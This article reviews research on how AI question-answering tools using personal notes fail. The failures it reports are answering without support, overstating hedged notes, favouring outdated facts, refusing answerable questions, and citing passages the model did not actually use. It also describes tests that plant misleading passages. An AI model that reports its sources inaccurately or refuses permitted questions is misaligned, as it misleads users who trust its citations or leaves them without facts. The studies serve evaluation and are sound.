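| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 (16.7%) |

GPT-5.4 got 28.6% right without any documents, so retrieval helped a lot. The three products were almost equally accurate when they answered. Google's product had the highest overall accuracy, but it also answered nearly every question that its documents could not support.

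The search step may explain part of the difference. CustomGPT.ai's product abstained 289 times on questions that the documents did answer, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned nothing to cite. Google's search attached passages to nearly every question, so its model almost always had some text to work from. If the model then answers from memory, its answer can appear beside sources that do not contain it.

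All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai and designed the test, though they released their logs and their product did not come first on their own main score. Eighteen questions is also a very small sample. The gap between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI is three questions against four, which is no evidence that one is better. The gap between Google and the other two is far too large to be chance, since the 95% interval for Google's rate runs from 90.2% to 99.7%.

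The products also received different prompts. OpenAI's and Google's were instructed to rely on the documents and given wording for declining to answer. CustomGPT.ai's platform does not accept such an instruction with each question, so its product ran without one and still abstained most often. All the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and longer reasoning might change the results in either direction. The Google product was a search tool for developers, not Gemini Notebook, so the 98.1% is not a figure for Gemini Notebook. Finally, every question was about a public fact.

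### Scoring wrong answers and abstentions

Ordinary accuracy treats an abstention and a wrong answer alike. Do Rosario and colleagues instead used a score based on a proposal by Kalai and colleagues:

*Q* = P(correct) − *k* × P(wrong).

P(correct) and P(wrong) are the shares of all questions that the product answered correctly and incorrectly. Abstentions score zero, and *k* is the penalty for a wrong answer.

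The formula implies a level of confidence below which a product does better to abstain. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, and abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile when

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, which is the same as *p*(1 + *k*) > *k*, or *p* > *k*/(*k* + 1).

Do Rosario and colleagues set *k* at 4, so the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. A guess about the warranty with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.3 − 4 × 0.7 = −2.5 points on average. With *k* = 0, the threshold is 0, every guess is worth making, and *Q* is ordinary accuracy.

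When the documents did not contain the answer to a question, the researchers also counted any answer as wrong, even if it was true. OpenAI's product scored 0.862, Google's 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai's 0.767, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance. OpenAI's product stayed first at all four penalties they tried for wrong answers, from 1 to 9. Google's was second at the lower penalties but fell behind CustomGPT.ai's at a penalty of about 5.6, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 85%.

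The right value of *k* depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A wrong guess matters little to someone looking for a half-remembered note, because they will open the note anyway, but someone deciding whether to pay for a repair that the warranty might cover has more to lose and should want a higher penalty. The products were given no information about the scoring, so the test measured their normal behavior rather than their ability to follow a rule about confidence.

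### Why public facts understate the danger

In 53 trials, Google's product answered a question even though the documents did not contain the answer, and 33 of those answers were correct. Do Rosario and colleagues attribute the correct answers to the model's memory. An ordinary accuracy score counts all 33 as successes. A model may well have read who won a prize in 1987, but it has never read when Marek fitted a valve, so the same readiness to answer would produce many more wrong answers to questions about private notes.

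Do Rosario and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, because they did not test private documents. A model might abstain more readily when it remembers nothing relevant. But Google's product also gave 20 wrong answers in those 53 trials, so it sometimes answered even when it lacked the right answer. The Minecraft questions are a closer match for private facts, because most of the models finished training before the new wiki pages existed. When models had to answer those questions without a search, even the most accurate one scored only 19.8%, although it attempted 97.7% of them. Thakur and colleagues attribute its correct answers to guesses based on the game's older rules.

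A product's accuracy also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. In the test of commercial products that share was only 1.8%, so Google's product could answer nearly all of the unanswerable questions and still have the highest accuracy. People probably ask about things missing from their own notes more often than that, because they forget what they wrote down. Suppose that 20 of every 100 questions have no answer in the notes, that the model can't answer those from its training either, and that a product gets 97% of the other 80 right. If it answers 98% of the 20, it will give about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. If it answers 22% of them, it will give about seven. A test with only answerable questions would not show this difference.

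### Questions with a false premise

Some questions assume something that never happened. Suppose the user asks, "When did I agree to Marek's service plan?" No note mentions a service plan, but Note B records that the user agreed with Marek on a price for a valve on 17 March. A model could wrongly answer "On 17 March" and cite Note B, which would seem to support the answer.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) reports this error in a system built on a small model. When asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, the system found reports of his 2022 win and confirmed that he had won a second. For other questions, it inferred who had held a post in a given period from biographical details about the surrounding years. The researchers counted about 14 such cases among the 65 questions on which the system did worse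 than the same model answering from memory. These errors got past a step that checked each claim against the retrieved text before the system answered.

A search can make it harder for a model to reject a false premise. In Xie and colleagues' test, models correctly declined 69.6% of false-premise questions without a search and 60.7% with one. One of the questions was how many eggs tigers lay, which a model can reject from general knowledge. General knowledge can't help with the service plan, because agreeing to one is ordinary. The model would have to notice that the notes never mention it.

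A model can also make a mistake by denying the premise of a question. If the notes don't mention a service plan, the grounded answer is "Your notes do not record a service plan." The notes don't support "You never agreed to a service plan," because the user may have agreed by phone and written nothing down. Thakur and colleagues therefore count unsupported denials separately from correct abstentions. Denials made up 13.8% of replies to their unanswerable questions after one search and 17.5% when models could search again.

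Without a search, 8 of 13 models correctly abstained less often when allowed to reason before answering, and none did so more often. More than half of the lost abstentions became denials. With a search, the effect of reasoning varied from model to model.

### The cost of abstaining too often

A product may decline to answer even when the answer is in the notes. In the August test, CustomGPT.ai's product declined to answer 334 times, and in 289 of those cases (87%) the answer was in the documents. This proportion is so high partly because few of the questions lacked an answer in the documents, and it would fall in an archive with more gaps. Even so, a user who takes "I could not find a warranty" to mean that there is no warranty may pay for a repair that was covered.

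Training a model to abstain can make it decline many questions it could have answered. Thakur and colleagues tested a small model before and after other researchers trained it to decline when its documents lack the answer. Its correct abstentions rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. When it answered, it was about as accurate as before. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the training was not designed for this test, which also allows answers from the model's memory.

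Other models did well on both measures. With one search, Google's Gemma 4 31B abstained correctly on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones, though the researchers had also used it to check the questions. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next abstained correctly on 13% of the unanswerable questions. Larger models gave more accurate answers, but neither size nor release date predicted how well a model abstained, so a newer model won't necessarily be better at saying that the notes lack an answer.

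### Does it help to say "use only the notes"?

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest remedy, and in some tests it works very well. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models short reference texts and three-part questions. The texts often covered only some of the parts. The basic prompt just introduced the text as reference material. Another version added an instruction to answer only from that material and to say when it did not cover a part.

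In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models already instructed to use only the supplied passages. He added a rule to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. The table compares his results with two results from studies described above.

| Test | When the answer was missing | When the answer was available |
|---|---|---|
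| Mohammadi: use only the material | Unsupported claims fell from 71% to 0% of parts for one model, and from 90% to 6% for the other | The first model withheld nothing; the second withheld 7% of parts, up from 1% |
| Setiawan: abstain if information is lacking | Models answered 1% of questions or fewer; before the rule, the worst case was 26.7% | The share of questions answered fell from 91.7% to 79.3% |
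| Thakur and colleagues: use only the passage | Models declined 93% to 99% | Models declined 33% to 78%, against 5% to 19% when they could also use memory |
| Xie and colleagues: consider abstaining | Correct abstentions rose from 50.2% to 60.2% | Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 69.9% |

The losses in the last column are less serious than they look. Just over half of the answers that Setiawan's rule suppressed had been wrong. In Thakur and colleagues' version, each model received a single passage, which was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions. A model that followed the instruction had to decline many of the rest. When the search fails, declining is better than inventing an answer, but it still leaves the user without the fact.

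The August test gives reason not to rely on such an instruction. Google's product had one, along with wording for declining, but it still answered in 53 of the 54 trials where the answer was absent. The absence may have been harder to detect because Google's product worked from a search of 1,000 web documents, while Mohammadi's models had a short text written for the test. But the models and the exact instructions also differed, so the comparison cannot show what caused the different results. Mohammadi's test had only 30 cases, all of which he wrote himself.

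Even a model that follows the instruction may overstate claims in the material. Mohammadi's models turned "most programmes require 6.5" into an unqualified statement that the required score is 6.5. A stricter judge model found unsupported additions of this sort in 17% and 19% of the parts that the material covered. Similarly, a model could turn the note "Marek thinks it's usually two years" into "The warranty is two years".

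The instruction also does not protect against a false note. Setiawan altered one passage per question so that it supported a wrong answer, and placed it among four passages that did not contain the answer. The models were still told to abstain if information was lacking, but they answered 41.6% of these questions, usually with the false name or figure he had planted. The instruction applies only when the passages lack information, and these passages appeared to contain enough.

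## How can an answer be wrong when the right notes were found?

Suppose the search returns every note about the boiler, including two more that the user wrote after talking to Marek: "Marek thinks the warranty is usually two years" and "Price doesn't include fitting". The model can still misreport the notes in several ways.

| Error | What the notes record | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating a tentative note | Marek thinks the warranty is usually two years | "The warranty is two years" |
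| Joining facts from two notes | A quote on 3 March, an agreement on 17 March | "You agreed to pay 520 on 3 March" |
| Misattribution | Ana paid 90 for her boiler service | "You paid 90 for your boiler service" |
| Preferring an old note to its correction | 480, then 520 | "You agreed to pay 480" |
| Dropping a negation or condition | The price doesn't include fitting | "The price includes fitting" |
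| Adding a plausible detail | "It will be 520, said yes" | "You agreed to pay 520, including tax" |

A model can't avoid false joins by using one note at a time, because the right answer also combines Notes A and B. The user can catch most of the errors in the table by reading the cited note. The old price is harder to catch, because Note A does contain 480.

### Claims that go further than the notes

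In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested three products on the kind of collection a journalist might build for a story. It held 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. Their five questions ranged from one about the main arguments for a ban to a request for specific testimony, with page numbers, from one court case. They gave each product 10, 100 or all 300 documents.

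The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM in July 2025, and ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, all through paid subscriptions. ChatGPT accepted only 100 documents per project, so it gave 10 responses and the other two gave 15 each. One of them read all 40 responses sentence by sentence and marked what the documents did not support.

Two of NotebookLM's 15 responses (13%) contained at least one hallucination, compared with 40% for each of ChatGPT and Gemini. The most common problem was that the products interpreted the documents too confidently. They described an article as written for a general audience when nothing in it indicated that, or presented a senator's opinion as fact. Similarly, "Marek says the old valve is dangerous" could become "The old valve is dangerous", and the user would no longer know that the claim came from Marek, who has a valve to sell. Several other errors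 were made-up quotations, and a few were invented names or figures. One of the worst errors was ChatGPT's description of a possible ban as a response in kind to Chinese policy, a claim that was not in the document it cited.

Gemini received all the documents directly in its prompt, so a failed search can't explain its errors. ChatGPT and NotebookLM used retrieval, so some of their errors may have come from a failed search.

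Faulty responses from Gemini contained four hallucinations on average, compared with three from NotebookLM and 1.5 from ChatGPT, so finding one is a good reason to check the rest of the answer. The percentages are the share of responses with at least one hallucination, and a long summary has many more chances to contain one than a one-line answer about a price.

The sample is too small to rank the products with confidence. If the 12 faulty responses had fallen at random among the 40, NotebookLM would have had two or fewer about 7% of the time. Hagar and colleagues call the rates directional. The products also used different models and handled documents differently, so the test can't show which difference made NotebookLM do better.

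Newer systems still add unsupported claims. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) compared four systems that answer questions about past conversations, and checked every factual claim in their answers against the original conversations. The share of answers with no unsupported claim ranged from 62.2% to 82.3%. Counting only the claims that made up the answer itself raised the lowest system's share to 76.7%. So in more than a third of that system's faulty answers, only the surrounding detail was unsupported, like "including tax" in the table above.

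In the same test, the opposite problem also occurred, and 4.5% to 8.7% of answers were fully grounded but not correct, depending on the system. A grounded answer can be incorrect because it leaves something out, for example by naming only two of the three people the user asked about.

Models can overstate a claim even when they only have to reword a single sentence. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then used a judge model to decide which version expressed more certainty. One report listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, but the rewritten sentence presented it as the explanation.

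The radiology sentences are the better guide to personal notes, because each describes a patient the model has never read about. When Claude Opus 4.7 paraphrased them, it raised the certainty of 17% of the sentences and lowered the certainty of 10%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each raised it in about 16% and lowered it in about 3%. The researchers chose half of the sentences because they contained words such as "suggests", so the models would probably make fewer of these changes in notes with fewer hedges.

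Instructions helped only partly. Belem and colleagues told five models to preserve the meaning of the scientific sentences, add nothing unsupported and keep the same level of certainty. The share of paraphrases that changed the certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases in certainty no longer outnumbered decreases, but a model may still overstate or understate the certainty of any particular note.

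### Notes that contradict each other

Note B updates the price in Note A without mentioning the old price. You can't rely on a search to put the newer note first, because the old and new versions of a fact usually match a question about equally well. When *StaleBench* (2026) tested similarity search on real facts that had changed over time, the search returned the outdated version 53% of the time. The boiler notes are a harder case, because only the outdated note contains the word "valve".

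An answer may still be wrong when the newer note is found as well. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced older ones about the same fact. For example, an early statement named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one named Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer under these rules was Kyd.

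For each of 74 questions, the researchers compared two prompts of four statements. One prompt contained the new statement and three unrelated ones. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated one. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered all 74 questions correctly with the first prompt. With the second, Qwen2.5-7B answered 33 correctly (44.6%) and Qwen3-14B answered 65 (87.8%). In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated fact.

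More search results made the problem worse. When a keyword search returned about 34 statements instead of four, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the full set of 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though the results always included the newest statement. Returning more notes therefore makes a search more likely to find the correction, but it can make a model less likely to use it.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for private notes. Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and many of the other outdated statements also matched common knowledge, so the models' memory favoured the wrong answer. Training gives a model no reason to prefer one private figure over another, such as 480 over 520. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names to separate the effect of memory from that of the outdated statements. The larger of the two models also made far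 fewer errors, and both were small by current standards.

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on 400 scenarios they wrote, in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without openly contradicting it. For instance, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up the utilities for a new apartment in Portland. They placed both remarks in a long chat history and gave the models all or most of it, always including both remarks, so the models didn't depend on a search to find them.

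They asked about each scenario in three ways. The table gives the results for scenarios in which both remarks concern the same fact, as Notes A and B do. The questions in the table are adapted to the boiler.

| Type of question | Boiler version | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | "Is Marek's price still 480?" | 92% | 35% |
| Assumes the old fact | "Write to Marek to confirm the 480." | 30% | 2% |
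| Depends on the fact without stating it | "How much should I set aside for Marek?" | 71% | 29% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but usually went along with a request that took the fact for granted. A user who half-remembers a price is therefore safer asking what it is than stating the remembered figure as fact.

All the models did worse overall when the change was indirect. In one scenario, a user cycles to work every day and later mentions a broken leg, which should rule out cycling for a while. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 69% of such changes when asked directly, but resisted the false assumption in only 14% of cases. Chao and colleagues designed the scenarios to be subtle, so these figures do not apply to notes with an explicit correction such as "Price now 520, not 480".

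Separate memory software did not reliably help. On questions that assumed the old fact, one system, LightMem, retrieved the new remark 77.5% of the time but still answered wrongly 99% of the time. Chao and colleagues then built a prototype that compares each new remark with the stored ones and marks any that are now out of date. With the same small model, the overall score rose from 8.7% to 68%. This suggests that it is easier to resolve a contradiction when a note arrives than when someone asks a question months later. A user can do this by hand, either crossing out the 480 in Note A or adding a line to the note.

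When two notes conflict, a model may answer from one without mentioning the other. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers placed two contradictory statements in longer texts and asked models for a person's name. In texts of about 1,000 words, almost every reply gave one name without mentioning the other. The prompt discouraged comment by asking for the name alone, but the models still didn't mention most of the contradictions when the researchers removed that instruction.

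Whether an answer should mention both versions depends on why the notes differ. For the valve, the user needs the latest price, perhaps with a mention that it used to be 480. If Marek recommends replacing the valve and another plumber recommends cleaning it, a good answer reports both opinions. If one note gives the price of the valve and another the price of the labour, the notes don't conflict, and the answer should combine them.

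In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make these distinctions. Human annotators sorted 458 questions by whether and how the web pages found for them disagreed, and the researchers defined an appropriate response for each type. With an ordinary prompt, models responded appropriately to 59% to 68% of the questions. Yet on average more than 90% of the factual sentences in their answers were grounded, because an answer that reports only one side of a disagreement can be accurate about that side.

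Differences of opinion were the hardest type of conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, handled them appropriately in 36.2% of cases, compared with 74.2% for outdated or false information. It tended to give only one view or favour one strongly. When the researchers had the model identify the type of conflict before answering, it handled differences of opinion appropriately in 73.3% of cases. That step may work less well on personal notes, because the web pages often came with a title and publication date, while a note like the one about Ana's boiler has no date.

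A year later, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 5,781 examples covering six kinds of conflict, including changes over time and differences of perspective, and found that the models still fell short in resolving them.

### When personal notes distort general facts

Notes can also mislead a model when the question isn't about them. Suppose the user asks, "How long does a boiler valve usually last?", and one note records that the old valve failed after four years. A model might answer "About four years", which is true of that valve but is little evidence of how long valves usually last.

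Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *When Personalization Misleads*, using the chat histories of 500 users. They paired each history with one question about the user's past and one general factual question. They chose factual questions that resembled topics in the history but could not be answered from it.

When the software added retrieved parts of the history to the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.8% of the factual questions correctly, Qwen2.5-14B 30% and Qwen2.5-7B 40.4%. Accuracy fell as the researchers included more of the history. They built a correction that detects when the history is interfering with a factual answer and removes its effect on the model's internal calculations. This raised all three models' accuracy to 80.8%, so the history accounted for much of the loss. However, the correction lowered accuracy on the personal questions by 4 to 10 percentage points.

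These figures describe a deliberately difficult case with small models, and the instructions probably made it harder. The models had to answer "based on the relevant chat history", which did not contain the answer, but the judge model accepted only replies that included the right answer. A model that replied "Your history does not mention this" would have been marked wrong despite following its instructions. The wrong answers therefore include both distorted facts and what may have been reasonable abstentions.

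Sun and colleagues also simulated the effect on learning, with small models as students and larger ones as teachers. Students were 10.5% less accurate on average after lessons from a teacher that had the user's history than after lessons from one that didn't. But the researchers asked the teacher without the history to explain each answer in detailed steps, and the teacher with it to answer concisely. The shorter explanations could account for some of the difference.

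The study is still a good reason to ask general questions in a separate chat that has no access to the notes. Otherwise the model may answer with a mistaken belief that the user once wrote down.

### When the note itself is wrong

A model that avoids every error described so far will still repeat a mistake in the notes, such as a price that the user misheard. More and more notes come from software that transcribes calls and meetings, and this software makes mistakes too.

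Jawaid and colleagues measured such mistakes for REMORA, their assistant that records conversations. They used public recordings of people reading English aloud, for which correct transcripts already exist, and calculated the word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

*S* is the number of words the software replaced with wrong ones, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words in the correct transcript. The researchers then added noise or echo to the recordings. A lower ratio of speech to noise, in decibels (dB), means louder noise.

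| Recording | Word error rate | Wrong words | Missing words | Added words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 5.70% | 5.36% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| Noise at 20 dB | 7.24% | 6.77% | 0.20% | 0.26% |
| Noise at 10 dB | 9.29% | 8.67% | 0.20% | 0.42% |
| Noise at 5 dB | 10.58% | 9.85% | 0.27% | 0.46% |
| Mild echo | 10.03% | 9.31% | 0.33% | 0.40% |
| Harder speakers and recordings, no added noise | 12.33% | 11.29% | 0.40% | 0.64% |

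At the loudest noise level, a 500-word conversation would contain about 49 wrong words but only one or two missing ones, so the transcript would still read fluently. A missing price would prompt the user to check, but "It will be 550, said yes" looks exactly like a correct note. Mild echo did almost as much damage as the loudest noise, and two people talking in an ordinary room produce echo all the time.

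Jawaid and colleagues acknowledge that grounding gives no protection if the software writes 550 instead of 520. Their remedy is to keep the transcript's original wording next to the summary that the assistant searches, so that a user with doubts can read it. This would expose an error in the summary but not a misheard price, because the wrong number is in the transcript too. To catch that, the user would need the recording or Marek's invoice.

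The error rates are approximate because the researchers had transcribed 8,171 of a planned 19,175 recordings, which they did not choose at random. They also didn't measure how many of the wrong words were important, or how many ended up in answers. Real phone calls are probably harder to transcribe than people reading aloud, since speakers interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished.

Language models can also introduce errors into the notes themselves when users save a model's summaries. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase radiology sentences five times, each time starting from the previous version. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five. Saving a summary of a call, and later a summary of several summaries, is a similar process. Marek's guess about the warranty could then appear in the notes as a definite two years.

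## Do the citations show where an answer came from?

A cited note may not support the answer. Even if it does, the model may not have used it to produce the answer. How much you can conclude from a citation depends partly on how the software made it.

### How software makes citations

A model that adds labels to its answer as it writes can add the wrong one. The software can reject a label that matches no passage, but a wrong label that matches a real passage looks the same as a correct one.

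If a search adds the citations after the model has written its answer, the search returns the closest passage to each sentence, even when no passage supports that sentence. You can't tell from the match what the model used to write the answer.

In a third method, software copies quotations directly from the source so that the model can't alter them. Willison, who blogs about programming with language models, credits Matt Yeung with this pattern, called "Deterministic Quoting". Anthropic's *Citations* describes a similar feature for developers who use Claude. The software splits documents into sentences, Claude indicates which sentences it is citing for each claim, and the software extracts their text. Anthropic guarantees that the citations contain "valid pointers to the provided documents", but not that the sentences support the claim.

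| Method | Errors it rules out | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes labels with the answer | Labels that match no passage, if the software checks them | Citing the wrong passage; citing a passage the model did not use |
| A search adds citations afterwards | Links to passages that don't exist | Citing a similar passage that doesn't support the sentence; any link to what the model used is accidental |
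| The software copies exact quotations | Invented or altered quotations | Quoting real words that don't support the claim, or that the model did not use |

Requiring exact quotations would have prevented the made-up quotations that Hagar and colleagues found in their test for journalists. But a verified quotation proves only that the words are in your notes. A model could tell you "You agreed to pay 480" and accurately quote "Marek quotes 480 for the boiler valve", which records an offer, not an agreement.

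*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which examines quotations behind medical claims, distinguishes two ways a claim can go beyond its quotation. It may overstate a point in the quotation, such as Marek's guess about the warranty, or add a point that isn't there, such as "including tax".

A quotation can also leave out context that supports the answer. Claude receives a document's title but can't cite it. If Note B mentions the valve only in its title, "Boiler valve", the quotation "It will be 520, said yes" won't show the user that it refers to the valve. Claude also can't cite scanned pages that contain no extractable text, which excludes many handwritten notes.

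Choosing the right words to quote is harder than choosing the right document. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested two small open models on biomedical questions with five documents each. One model, Qwen3-8B, scored 58 out of 100 for citing the right documents but 6 for quoting the right words. When the software allowed only wording from the cited document, its quotation score rose to 17, but its document score fell to 43. The same restriction lowered the other model's quotation score from 29 to 21, even though every quotation now matched the cited document's wording. About 82% of citations went to the first two of the five documents, so a passage's position in the prompt probably affected whether the models cited it.

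### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a set of tests that provides the two usual measures of citation correctness. Both use a function φ(*P*, *s*), which is 1 if a set of passages *P* supports a sentence *s* and 0 if it doesn't. ALCE uses a small language model to decide whether the passages support the sentence.

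- **Citation recall** is 1 for a sentence that has at least one citation and whose cited passages, read together, support it. Otherwise it is 0. An answer's recall is the average over its sentences.
- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0. An answer's precision is the average over its citations.

A citation is irrelevant if the cited passage does not support the sentence on its own and the other passages cited for that sentence support it without that passage.

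Suppose a model gives this three-sentence answer about the boiler:

| Sentence | Notes cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You agreed to pay Marek 520 for the boiler valve." | A, B, D | 1 | A: 1, B: 1, D: 0 |
| "He had quoted 480 on 3 March." | A | 1 | A: 1 |
| "Ana paid 90 for a valve." | C | 0 | C: 0 |

Notes A and B together support the first sentence. Neither is irrelevant, because the sentence loses its support if either is removed. Note D, the article on typical prices, is irrelevant because Notes A and B are enough. The third sentence is unsupported because Ana paid for a service. Recall is therefore (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67, and precision is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.6.

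Removing the citation to Note D would raise precision to 3/4 and leave recall unchanged. If the first sentence cited only Note B, its recall would drop to 0, although the claim would still be grounded in the two notes the model received.

The scoring gives no partial credit. "You agreed to pay 520 for the valve, including tax", citing Notes A and B, gets 0 for recall and 0 for both citations, even though the notes support everything but the tax. The measures also don't cover whether an answer is useful. "Marek quoted 480 for the valve", citing Note A, gets a perfect score even though it doesn't answer the question. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the first passage and citing it, so ALCE also scores answers for correctness and fluency.

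Their 2023 results illustrate the weakness of adding citations afterwards. On one set of questions, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% and precision of 72.5% when it wrote citations while reading five passages. When it answered from memory and a search added the citations, both figures were 26.7%. Its answers from memory contained almost as many of the expected facts (38.3%, against 40.4%), so the main loss was in the citations. The models are long out of date, but a search still can't find support that the collection doesn't contain.

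### Correct citations that the model did not use

Suppose you ask a model for the capital of Germany, and one of its passages contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin." The model could take the answer from the passage, or it could answer from memory and then cite the passage because the two agree. You would see the same answer and citation in both cases.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls the second case post-rationalization. It defines a citation as correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and as faithful if, in addition, the model received the passage and the passage had a causal effect on the statement. A correct citation may therefore not be faithful.

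To look for post-rationalization, the researchers tested Command R+, Cohere's model for RAG, on real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked again. The phrase alone was no real evidence for the answer, so if the model cited that passage, it was probably just matching words.

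When the altered passage was relevant but not cited in the first answer, the model cited it in 57% of cases. The rate was 55% when the first answer had cited the passage for something else, and 12% when the passage was chosen at random. Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness.

The 57% doesn't show how often the error happens in ordinary use, because the researchers altered the passages to provoke it. They also counted only cases in which the phrase reappeared in the second answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. If the remaining cases count as avoiding the error, the rate falls to between 36% and 40%.

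Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found much lower rates. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

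On three sets of Wikipedia questions, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9.1%, 14.0% and 14.8% of sentences, compared with 2.9% on a set of web pages. With the same settings but without the added words, the model did not cite that passage for the sentence, so the words must have caused the change. The rate varied too much between sets for a single figure to describe a model.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for the result. The changed passage does contain some of the answer's words, so the model may be following its instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check by hand how often this happened. Even so, four words at the end of an unrelated plot summary are poor evidence, and a user who glanced at the passage might see the familiar wording and be satisfied.

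Research on how models work internally also suggests that answering and citing are partly separate. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal calculations from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more likely to add a citation.

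The model's decision whether to cite a document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected. They could restore more than 90% of missing citations by strengthening the parts of the model involved in this decision, with almost no effect on the answers. If larger models use similar cues, then given a question about "the valve", they would be more likely to cite Notes A and D than Note B, which gives the agreed price.

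### Changing a fact and asking again

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested more directly whether answers come from the passages, using six open models and 800 factual questions.

1. Give the model a question and five Wikipedia passages, and record its answer.
2. Find a figure, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
3. Replace that figure with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
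4. Ask the same question again.
5. If the model now gives the false figure, it used the passages. If it repeats the original figure, it used model memory. If it gives neither, discard the case.

In the boiler example, a tester would change 520 to 610 in Note B. If the model then answers 610, it has used the note, but if it still answers 520, it must have got the figure somewhere else.

When the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model answered that Apple released it on "June 29, 1967", which is false but grounded in the passages. When the passages gave 1866 as a date for the Seljuk Empire, the same model correctly answered that the empire began in 1037. It cited two of the passages for this answer, although none of the passages still contained that year.

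| Model | Claims that came from memory | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The two smallest models often left out citations. The other four added citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as they did for claims from the passages. A citation therefore didn't show whether a claim came from the passages or from the model's memory.

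The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the dates. The table shows results for changes of 18 to 40 years. With changes of two to five years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 8.5% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Changes of more than a century raised both rates above 16%. The test therefore partly measures how often a model sensibly rejects an absurd date, so the smallest changes give the best estimate of how often it ignores a believable passage.

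In about a quarter of the largest model's cases, the answer gave both the altered figure and the original, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues reasonably counted these answers as using the passages. Such a warning would be very useful to someone whose notes contain a mistake.

They then tried to detect memory claims with an automatic support check, a model that judges whether a passage supports a claim. They measured how often the check gave a random memory claim a lower score than a random claim from the passages. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The check succeeded 45% to 55% of the time across the six models, and none of these results differed reliably from chance. Three other checking models did no better.

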